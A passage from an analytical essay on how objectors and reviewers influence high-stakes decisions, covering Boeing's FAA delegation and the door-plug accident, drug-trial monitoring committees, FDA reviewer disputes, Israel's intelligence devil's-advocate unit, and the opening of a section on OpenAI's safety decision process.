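In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of these failures. The FAA may no longer delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must approve individual representatives, and companies may not pressure them or stop them from talking to the agency. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, it required the FAA to write a binding standard for manufacturers'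 safety management systems, the formal procedures companies use to find and reduce risks.

The law left representatives on Boeing's payroll and let FAA managers keep their right to overrule specialists. The law also ordered an expert panel to review companies with delegated powers over large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel, whose members included NASA and FAA staff, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

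The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference in 2021 by separating the management of its representatives from the business units and design teams. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organization chart. Managers who set an employee's pay might also have to investigate that employee's safety report. Koenig (2024) of the Associated Press emphasized that employees who check Boeing's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

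Some of the findings concerned FAA managers, who, according to agency staff, had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting them. In the rudder cable dispute, managers had at least received the specialists' recommendations before rejecting them. The panel asked for a rule requiring managers to consult the specialists, though it would not let the specialists veto a decision.

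The House committee had faulted representatives for not telling the FAA what they knew, but the panel objected that FAA staff were now pressing them for information outside their delegated work, such as problems with suppliers, and told the agency to stop. A representative whom the FAA uses as an informant will find it much harder to keep colleagues' trust than one who volunteers a concern, even though both may pass on the same facts. The FAA therefore still needs its own people in the factories. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

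### The door plug and delegation since

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a MAX 9, soon after takeoff from Portland. Nobody died. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that the review panel was still working at the time. Workers at Renton had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair nearby rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The Navy's SUBSAFE program would not have certified equivalent work on a submarine without a record of it.

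In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight on removing parts. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated failures in the same process. The accident was closer to Pierson's concern that rushed and poorly controlled factory work would introduce defects into planes. The main protections in the 2020 law could not have prevented it, because it did not involve a representative giving way under pressure on a design question. After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

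A 2024 rule requires manufacturers to have safety management systems, but existing manufacturers have until 2027 to comply. Pressure on representatives has also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The alleged violations included a Boeing employee pressing a representative to sign off a MAX in time for delivery, even though the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. The case suggests that the protections are incomplete, though the representative did identify a problem and the FAA proposed a penalty for the pressure.

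The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in mid-2025, so in 2026 Boeing's employees are still making findings on the government's behalf. The agency had taken back final certification of each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. Two weeks after proposing the fine, it announced that Boeing could again issue some of these certificates, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the production line, which is reasonable after the door plug, since that error happened on the factory floor. But in Boeing's weeks, the final decision to refuse a plane belongs to an employee of the company that wants to deliver it.

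## Medicine: trial monitors, operating rooms and drug reviewers

In medicine, a launch can be a dose of an experimental drug in a trial, a surgical operation or the approval of a drug for sale. The experts who monitor drug trials can only advise, yet companies nearly always do what they recommend. Some hospitals give every employee the right to stop a procedure, but staff often keep quiet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep any drug off the market, but its reviewers' superiors can overrule them.

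### Experts who see the results first

Large drug trials assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, usually without telling patients or doctors who got which, so a data monitoring committee has to check whether the drug is killing people. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 1967 report that the US National Institutes of Health applied to its heart trials. The paper recommends that a committee include at least a specialist in the disease and a statistician, with no significant ties to the sponsor (the company or agency running the trial).

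The committee sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, but the sponsor's staff do not, because anyone who knew how the drug was doing could adjust the trial in its favor. The FDA's own staff generally don't see them either, according to the agency's 2006 guidance. After each review, the committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, and it usually advises continuing. It can also object to part of a trial. In May 2022 the committee for a British Covid-19 trial advised against testing a higher steroid dose on any more patients who needed little or no oxygen. The trial went on recruiting patients on ventilators until March 2024, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

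### A stopping rule in numbers

A committee that checks a trial's results often enough will eventually see an apparent harm or benefit that is due to chance. The usual test has a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Checking the results five times at even intervals, with the same threshold each time, raises that risk to about 14%. Committees therefore agree on stricter thresholds, called stopping boundaries, before the results come in.

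*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes several kinds of stopping boundary. One uses the same p-value threshold, about 1.6%, at all five looks at the data. Another is very strict early, when the data are sparse, and relaxes to about 4% at the end. A Brazilian stroke trial that planned to enroll 690 patients had a boundary of 1.25% for its first look. The trial stopped early because the treatment worked: the result for the first 174 patients had a p-value of 0.4%, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 250 trials.

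Stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it for benefit. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial, which tested a way of reopening collapsed lungs, set the harm boundary for deaths at the 1% significance level.

Suppose a committee applies that 1% boundary to a trial with two equal groups in which 133 patients have died. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, so the expected number is 66.5 per group, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 133, or about 5.8. A two-sided 1% test requires one group to exceed the expected number by 2.58 standard deviations, or about 15 deaths. The boundary is therefore 82 deaths against 51. With only 50 deaths, the committee would need a more lopsided split, 35 against 15.

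A boundary this strict can miss real harm. The lung trial never crossed its boundary and ran to its planned end. About 55% of patients given the new treatment died within 28 days, compared with 49% of the other patients. Committees therefore treat boundaries as guidelines and can recommend stopping a trial before it reaches one.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks. Its main trial gave about 7,500 patients torcetrapib with Lipitor, an established cholesterol drug, and a similar number Lipitor alone. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease in decades. The next evening, the monitoring committee called to recommend stopping the trial. 82 patients had died in the torcetrapib group, compared with 51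 in the group taking Lipitor alone.

*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reported that senior executives discussed the call at 8 a.m. on Saturday and decided within three hours to stop the trial. By that night Pfizer had begun notifying the trial's hospitals and clinics and had abandoned the drug, on which it had spent nearly $1 billion. Pfizer's shares then fell 11%, cutting its market value by $21 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

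According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), nobody at Pfizer had seen the comparison before that Saturday, and the committee had found no reason to stop the trial a month earlier. In their final analysis, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007), Barter, Caulfield and colleagues estimated that the drug raised the risk of death by 58%, with a plausible range of 14% to 119%. They could not identify the mechanism. The committee had stopped the trial when it was fairly clear that the drug was harmful, though the size of the harm was still uncertain.

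This case clearly meets the test for an objection that changed the outcome. The trial was due to run until 2009 and Pfizer planned to apply for approval in 2007, but it stopped and gave the committee's recommendation as its reason (Pfizer, 2006).

### Why sponsors follow advice they can refuse

Pfizer could formally have rejected the committee's recommendation. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), only the sponsor can stop a trial, and the FDA calls committees advisory "in almost all cases". But a sponsor that has seen none of the results has little basis for disputing the recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has the real authority, which Thiokol's engineers lacked because their executives had seen the same data.

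A sponsor also can't easily keep a refusal quiet. The European Medicines Agency strongly advises sponsors to notify regulators and the ethics committees that approved the trial if they reject a recommendation to stop it. If the two sides cannot agree, the monitoring committee may contact those bodies itself. Calis and colleagues likewise recommend that sponsors promptly report a refusal and their reasons, so that regulators can act on their own. Draft FDA guidance from 2024 would have sponsors report every safety-related recommendation to the agency, according to the National Law Review. Doctors who learned of a dispute might also pull their patients out of the trial.

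Pfizer would have gained very little by continuing the trial, which counted deaths in both groups, so the harm would have shown up in the data Pfizer needed for approval. A shuttle manager who overrode a warning, by contrast, could usually expect a safe flight. Monitoring committees may therefore owe much of their influence to the way trials record harm, and organizations that copied only the committee would probably benefit less.

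The arrangement is weaker when the sponsor attends the committee's meetings. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, describes how staff from the US government's heart institute, which funded the Women's Health Initiative trials, attended the committee's meetings and at times pressed it about what to recommend. Outside experts who depend on government grants may be reluctant to resist. Company trials have had conflicts of interest too. The chair of the committee for an important trial of the painkiller Vioxx had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, which later withdrew it because it harmed the heart.

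### Stopping the line at Virginia Mason

Hospital staff may have only seconds to prevent an error such as surgery on the wrong knee, whereas a trial monitoring committee has weeks or months between reviews. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adapted a practice from Toyota, whose assembly workers can stop the line when they see a defect. Since 2002, all of the center's employees have had the right and duty to stop any activity they see is likely to harm a patient and file a Patient Safety Alert. Senior managers must respond immediately to serious cases, and the work resumes only after they have made it safe.

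Reports rose from a few a month to hundreds a month within several years. This was probably more because staff became willing to report hazards than because care became more dangerous, so the number of alerts cannot show whether care became safer. Many alerts concern hazards staff noticed in routine work, and few involve a junior person interrupting a surgeon. Virginia Mason employed its doctors, whereas surgeons at many American hospitals are independent and bring in patients, so administrators there have less control over them.

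A right to stop work helps only if someone notices the danger. In November 2004 Mary McClinton, a patient at Virginia Mason, died after staff injected her with an antiseptic instead of the dye used for imaging. Both liquids were clear, and their containers had no labels. The hospital publicly admitted the error and changed how it handled such liquids.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the whole team to stop before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Someone reads the items aloud, and the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and the site. Team members also introduce themselves, partly because people who have already spoken find it easier to speak again. The person running the checklist is supposed to keep the team from moving on until it finishes the items for each stop, so the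 checklist works somewhat like a required sign-off.

In 2009 a team led by the surgeons Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande reported on eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported on 101 of them, covering more than 200,000 operations in the three months before adoption and the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

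| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations compared | 7,688 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| How hospitals adopted the checklist | They joined a study, with local leaders and training | The province required it |

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a fall in deaths close to the one in the earlier study. The same proportional fall would have meant about 350 fewer deaths in three months. There were actually about 64 fewer, and the plausible range ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

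Half of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study were in poorer countries, and deaths there fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals resembled the richer group and had less room to improve. The study also had no comparison group, so other improvements or the presence of observers could explain part of its result.

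Hospitals also used the checklist differently. Ontario hospitals reported completing it in nearly every operation, but a completed form doesn't show that anyone stopped and listened. Observers in English operating rooms often found team members missing or busy with other tasks during the checks. The best evidence that the checklist can work comes from a randomized study in two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, which introduced it to one surgical specialty after another. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall drop in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps where teams use it seriously, but the 2009 study's drop of nearly half is too optimistic an estimate for a typical hospital in a rich country.

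### Does training make people speak up?

US veterans' hospitals ran a large program that combined crew resource management training, borrowed from aviation, with briefings before operations. In a 2010 study, surgical deaths fell 18% in the 74 hospitals that had trained their staff and 7% in the 34 that had not yet done so. But the hospitals did not receive the training in random order, and the effect of staff speaking up is hard to separate from that of the briefings.

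Studies of whether people actually speak up are less encouraging. In one experiment, trainee anesthetists challenged their seniors more effectively in a simulated operation after an instructor had reviewed an earlier attempt with them and taught them a method. In a later randomized trial, practicing anesthetists who took a workshop on speaking up spoke up no more in a simulation than colleagues who had not taken it. A 2020 review by Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe also found mixed results, and many studies in the field rely on people's reports of how confident they feel, without checking what they do.

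The anesthetists in the second trial had years of experience with how surgeons react to being challenged, and a short workshop may not outweigh that. Training would probably help more where the surgeon has just asked for objections, or where managers have visibly backed someone who stopped an operation.

### What an FDA reviewer can do

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective and get the agency's approval. Physicians, statisticians and other scientists at the FDA each write a review, but a manager makes the decision. Reviewers who disagree can record their disagreement and appeal, first within their part of the agency and then to the commissioner's office. The FDA normally publishes the reviews after it approves a drug, so outsiders can read the arguments of reviewers who were overruled.

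Accelerated approval leaves the most room for disagreement. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a laboratory or other early measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make a protein called dystrophin, and most die young. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, helps some of them make a small amount of a shortened version. The main trial had 12 boys. In a later study, treatment raised average dystrophin from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that this was not enough for accelerated approval, after dozens of patients and parents pleaded for the drug.

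Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office reviewing eteplirsen, agreed with his staff that the agency should reject it. He thought nobody had shown that the small amount of dystrophin it produced helped patients, and he called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". He worried that families would face risk and expense for nothing, and that approval would set a precedent for other companies.

Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug center, decided in July to approve it. She argued that the increase in dystrophin was small but real, and that patients with a milder form of the disease benefit from having some of the protein. The drug seemed fairly safe, and boys with a fatal disease had few alternatives. According to the appeal record, she had also said that Sarepta needed the approval to raise money for further research. Unger considered this irrelevant to whether the drug worked.

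Unger appealed. A board chaired by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, reviewed the dispute, and Borio sided with him on the evidence. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016. The appeal delayed the approval by about nine weeks but did not change it.

European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018. Sarepta missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for the confirmatory trial and kept selling the drug. In 2019 Unger signed a refusal of a sister drug, citing infections and possible kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and another senior official reversed him within four months. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial meant to confirm the benefit of the sister drug and a third one had missed its main goal. Those results support Unger's doubts about the whole approach, but they don't prove that eteplirsen doesn't work, since it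 acts on a different part of the gene. Ten years after the approval, though, families still lack the evidence Woodcock had expected Sarepta to supply.

### Elevidys

Sarepta's next Duchenne treatment was Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy that costs $3.2 million and makes muscles produce a much shorter version of dystrophin. FDA reviewers doubted that the amount of this artificial protein predicted any benefit. The agency's outside advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval, and in June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for biological products, overruled his staff and granted it for boys aged four and five.

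That October the confirmatory trial, in 125 boys, missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up. In June 2024 Marks relied on these to extend approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. Two senior officials, Nicole Verdun and Lola Fashoyin-Aje, had recommended against it. They argued that secondary measures could not make up for missing the main goal, since a trial with many measures will usually show a few favorable ones by chance. Marks answered that the evidence as a whole also suggested a benefit and that boys would lose muscle they could not regain if treatment were delayed.

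In 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Neither could walk, which put them in the group that Marks had added. His critics had objected mainly that the drug might not work, so the deaths do not show that the critics foresaw the danger. But a rare risk of death is much harder to justify when the benefit is in doubt.

A third patient died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy, and in July 2025 the FDA asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use* reported that Sarepta refused. The company agreed to stop a few days later, and before the end of the month the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November the FDA limited the approval to those patients and required its strongest warning about liver damage.

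Approval shifted the burden of persuasion from Sarepta to the FDA, which then had to convince the company or begin a legal process against it. That process can be slow. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the FDA did not force it off the market until 2023. A reviewer who loses the argument over approval may therefore have less chance of winning it later, even with better evidence.

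### Overruled in both directions

Marks was forced out of the agency in March 2025 after clashing with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over vaccines. Vinay Prasad, a critic of Marks's decisions on Elevidys, took over the biologics center. In June the FDA placed Verdun on leave without publicly explaining why, so there is no good evidence that her dissent on Elevidys was the reason.

Prasad overruled reviewers too, but often to restrict a product they wanted to approve. In May 2025 he narrowed the approvals of two Covid-19 vaccines against his staff's recommendations, according to memos the FDA later released. He argued that the benefit for healthy younger people was too uncertain without new trials, while his staff thought the existing evidence was good enough. A veto for reviewers would have kept eteplirsen off the market in 2016, but it would not have settled this dispute,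 because the reviewers wanted the broader approvals.

The drug center also had a dispute over a program that promised decisions on favored drugs within one or two months. Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with decades at the FDA, became head of the center in November 2025 and moved to retire about three weeks later, reportedly after objecting to how the agency's leaders were running the program.

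In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, saying the company had compared it with the wrong existing vaccine. Press reports said that Prasad had overruled the agency's vaccine staff, who wanted to review it. About a week after Moderna made the refusal public, the agency agreed to review a revised application. The staff's objection may have had little to do with the reversal, because Moderna had also asked for a meeting and drawn national attention to the case.

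## Israeli military intelligence: official devil's advocates after 1973

Since the 1970s, Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as Aman, has employed people whose job is to argue against its own analysts. Aman prepares intelligence estimates for both the government and the army, and Israel's defense plans assume that its warnings will leave enough time to respond. Drug reviewers and shuttle engineers can refuse to sign because someone has to propose the drug approval or the flight. For Aman's objectors, the equivalent of a launch is leaving a border lightly guarded, which an army that expects quiet can do without anyone's agreement. They have to persuade commanders to do something expensive.

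### The belief that Egypt would not attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and took it almost completely by surprise. The war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers.

In *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), the intelligence scholar Bar-Joseph explains why Aman's analysts expected peace. They thought Egypt could not retake the Sinai peninsula until it could neutralize Israel's air force, which required long-range attack aircraft it did not have. They also thought Syria would not fight alone. Good sources inside Egypt had supported this view, which Israelis call "the conception".

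In October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his generals that he would go to war without waiting for more weapons. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained the minutes, but Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, and the head of its Egyptian desk still believed that Sadat would wait. In April 1973 the agents warned of an attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed it because Syria wanted stronger air defenses, and the false alarm made the analysts more confident in their view. When Egyptian forces massed at the Suez Canal that autumn, Aman explained it as an exercise. When it saw more signs that did not fit an exercise, it decided that Egypt feared an Israeli attack.

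Zeira had also promised the cabinet several days' warning of any war. His promise relied heavily on listening devices planted in Egypt, which Aman failed to use when it needed them.

In the first days of October, one junior officer, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command's intelligence staff, objected in writing that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass his papers on to Aman's headquarters.

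### What the Agranat Commission changed

Prime Minister Golda Meir's government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its first report, in April 1974, blamed Aman's leaders for clinging to the conception and recommended removing Zeira and several other officers. It also held David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, responsible, and he resigned. The commission cleared Meir, but she resigned within days amid public anger.

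The commission also objected that Aman's research division alone made the national estimate. At the commission's urging, the army's regional commands, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry developed their own analysis. Its proposal for an intelligence adviser to the prime minister was much less successful. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, recalls that the agencies threatened to isolate any such adviser and that prime ministers did not want a go-between.

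Yosef Kuperwasser headed the research division for five years until 2006. After the attack of 2023 he described the other safeguards that Aman had adopted. Kuperwasser, in *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר* (a chapter on the "perfect storm" behind that failure), lists three besides rival analysis:

- a review unit that would argue against the research division's estimates;
- a duty on anyone who disagreed with an estimate to circulate a "different opinion" memo;
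- a list of telltale signs of war that required a warning even if analysts had an innocent explanation for them.

The last of these came closest to a binding rule. In 1973 analysts had explained away one warning sign after another. Under the new rule, having a good explanation for a sign no longer justified staying silent about it.

### Ipcha Mistabra

The review unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". In 2007, Kuperwasser described the unit as an office of experienced officers whom the analysts respected. It regularly criticized the research division's papers and wrote its own papers on possible sudden changes for the worse, even when nobody expected them. Its memos went directly to Aman's chief and all major decision-makers, but nobody had to act on them. Kuperwasser had recently run the division that the unit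 criticized, so he may have been generous in judging how well Aman took criticism.

The unit's standing has varied. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza and reports that the unit's effectiveness depended closely on how much Aman's chief trusted its head. Arguing against colleagues also strained the unit's relations with them. Tamir Hayman, Aman's chief from 2018 to 2021, turned the unit into a civilian body.

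By October 2023 the devil's advocate unit was tiny. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defense research institute, describe a staff of one civilian and a few reservists. *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* (All Israel News) cites an Army Radio report that the unit had two officers, who could review only the research division's work.

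The other safeguards had weakened too. "Different opinion" memos had always been rare, and Kuperwasser once thought this might be because official estimates already included the analysts' various views. He later wrote that, as far as he knew, Aman had stopped using the list of telltale signs long before 2023.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters across the border. They and other attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. According to the German broadcaster DW, the army's own inquiry, released in February 2025, found that Israel had wrongly believed Hamas did not want war. Planners had expected a ground invasion from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60.

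Israel had known of 2018 and 2022 versions of a Hamas plan for a mass assault, which it called "Jericho Wall". Few senior people seem to have seen it. *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, from Ynetnews, reports that the head of the army's operations division was never briefed on it. Ynetnews also reported that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff and a former head of Aman, first heard of the report two weeks into the war.

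Junior staff saw Hamas practicing for an attack. Unit 8200, Aman's electronic eavesdropping branch, described a drill in which fighters stormed a mock army post, and warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to Lawfare. A sergeant in the unit, known publicly as V, told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had rehearsed the Jericho Wall attack plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". The young women who watched the border cameras reported men with maps studying the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell report that a commander threatened one of them with a court-martial if she kept talking about such "nonsense".

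The head of Ipcha Mistabra also gave warnings, as he recalled in a letter obtained by Israel's Channel 12 and described in the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because Hamas's Palestinian rivals were recovering. He said both notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He made the same case at a strategy meeting on the 26th and to Aman's chief on the 27th.

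Kuperwasser wrote that nobody knew whether the unit had dissented on Gaza. The letter is the better evidence on this point because it gives dates and identifies meetings that other people attended. But the officer wrote it in December, after the attack had proved him right. Channel 12's headline also quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion.

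Judging by these accounts, V had the most alarming evidence but reached only a few officers. The unit's head reached everyone, but the argument he recalls making was about regional politics. Kuperwasser argues that if V had written a "different opinion" memo, it would have reached senior officers and required a response. He found that Aman had issued no such memo before the attack.

### Why nothing changed

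About two weeks before the attack, Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its estimate of Hamas. The review unit existed for this kind of task, but Kuperwasser reports that Aman gave it to the head of the research division's own Palestinian section. The section head concluded that the estimate should stand.

The rival analysts agreed with him. At least five bodies, including those in Shin Bet, the domestic security service, shared responsibility for warning about Gaza. But they used similar information and methods, much as an airline captain and dispatcher read the same weather reports, so they made the same mistake.

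On the night of 6 October 2023, Israel detected Hamas fighters activating Israeli SIM cards, along with other unusual movements. Officials found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Israel Hayom (2026) quotes an Aman investigation that found officials had attributed the activity to an exercise or to Hamas preparing for an Israeli attack. Aman had explained Egypt's preparations in the same two ways in 1973. Halevi asked for a skeptical review of the evidence that night, but the head of research, Amit Saar, later said he could not have changed the conception in a single night.

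Political leaders also had reasons to prefer the official estimate. Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they question or ignore warnings. Bar-Joseph writes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to preserve Hamas's rule in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. A warning about Hamas therefore challenged his policy as well as Aman's estimate. But Aman was willing to send him bad news. Between March and July 2023, it wrote to him four times that Israel's internal political conflict was weakening its deterrence. Those letters did not name Gaza as a likely source of attack, so the main failure was probably in the estimate itself.

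The army did not strengthen the Gaza border in response to the warnings. Hanauer and Connell cite a report that it moved two commando companies from there to the West Bank days before the attack.

### Are official dissenters discounted?

Kuperwasser says the review unit lost influence mainly because people knew its staff might not believe the contrary estimates they wrote.

Laboratory research partly supports him. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. In these, people, often students, typically worked on a business or forecasting problem after reading an expert's recommendation, and some also received a devil's advocate's critique of it. The critique improved their decisions on average.

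Schwenk compared assigned dissent with no dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. In some of their groups one member really held a minority view, and in others the experimenters had openly assigned someone to argue for it. They tried three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate personally agreed with the position. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of the three kinds of assigned advocate. In a related experiment, people who faced an assigned advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

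These short laboratory sessions cannot show how a permanent unit's reputation develops. But a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, with about 200 managers and other employees, similarly found that groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to seek only supporting information than groups with a devil's advocate.

It is rational to discount mandatory objections somewhat. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance, and an analyst would object in 40% of cases when one is coming and 4% when it is not (all figures are invented). An objection from that analyst should raise the estimate to about 17%. If a unit has to object every time, a commander learns nothing from the objection itself, and the estimate should stay at 2%. Any new evidence in the unit's memo still counts in full, but a busy commander who expects a routine objection may not read far enough to find it. A unit could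 reduce this problem by stating how likely it thinks its argument is to be right. Hanauer and Connell recommend standard terms for likelihood and confidence in all warnings.

However, sincere dissenters did no better in 2023. V and the border observers plainly believed what they reported. Kuperwasser warned officials that summer that leaving Hamas armed would be far worse than disarming it, and they replied that every professional thought Hamas was deterred. A unit paid to disagree probably does lose some influence for that reason, but here officials held the conception strongly enough to dismiss unpaid dissent too. Hanauer and Connell doubt a larger unit would have persuaded anyone.

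### The case for keeping the unit

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza argue that such a unit succeeds by making analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, which forces them to sharpen their arguments and state their assumptions. They think it is a mistake to judge the unit by whether its contrary estimates come true. This is plausible, and Schwenk's results point the same way. But the benefit is almost impossible to measure from outside, and a defense of the unit is too easy if no failure could count against it. By their own standard, the unit was doing badly in 2023, since analysts hardly competed over how to interpret Hamas.

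Aman has chosen to rebuild its devil's advocate unit. According to All Israel News, the unit is growing, can now review all of Aman, and is headed by a brigadier general. The higher rank should help it get information and attention. But in September 2023 its head could already write to every decision-maker, and none of them was obliged to answer him. Past reform efforts also give some reason for caution. In *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, Roll finds that earlier reviews of Israeli intelligence led only to partial reforms because the agencies resisted and politicians did not insist.

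### Red teams elsewhere

Other countries have similar groups, often called red teams. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell to write deliberately unconventional papers. The US Army ran a school for red-team officers from 2004 until 2021, and Britain's defense ministry publishes a red-teaming handbook. American intelligence standards also require analysts to consider plausible alternatives. This makes dissent part of every analyst's job, much as Naval Reactors makes safety everyone's job. The risk is that nobody specializes in it. Hanauer and Connell note that the United States abolished its national intelligence post for warning in 2011 on the grounds that all analysts shared the duty, yet analysts get little or no training in warning.

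Some red teams test plans instead of arguing against them, much as AI red teams try to make models misbehave. In a 2002 American war game called Millennium Challenge, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank 16 US warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organizers refloated the fleet and later restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. Restarting was reasonable because the organizers had thousands of troops in the field and other things to test, but it also meant that the people whose ideas had just failed decided what happened next.

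## OpenAI: who reviews a model and who decides

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, decides what to do with the results of the company's safety tests, much as the organizers of Millennium Challenge decided what to do with Van Riper's result. A group of senior employees advises him on whether a model is safe to release, and the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can reverse his decision. He does not need approval from either group to release a model.

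### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process for handling risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities most closely: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

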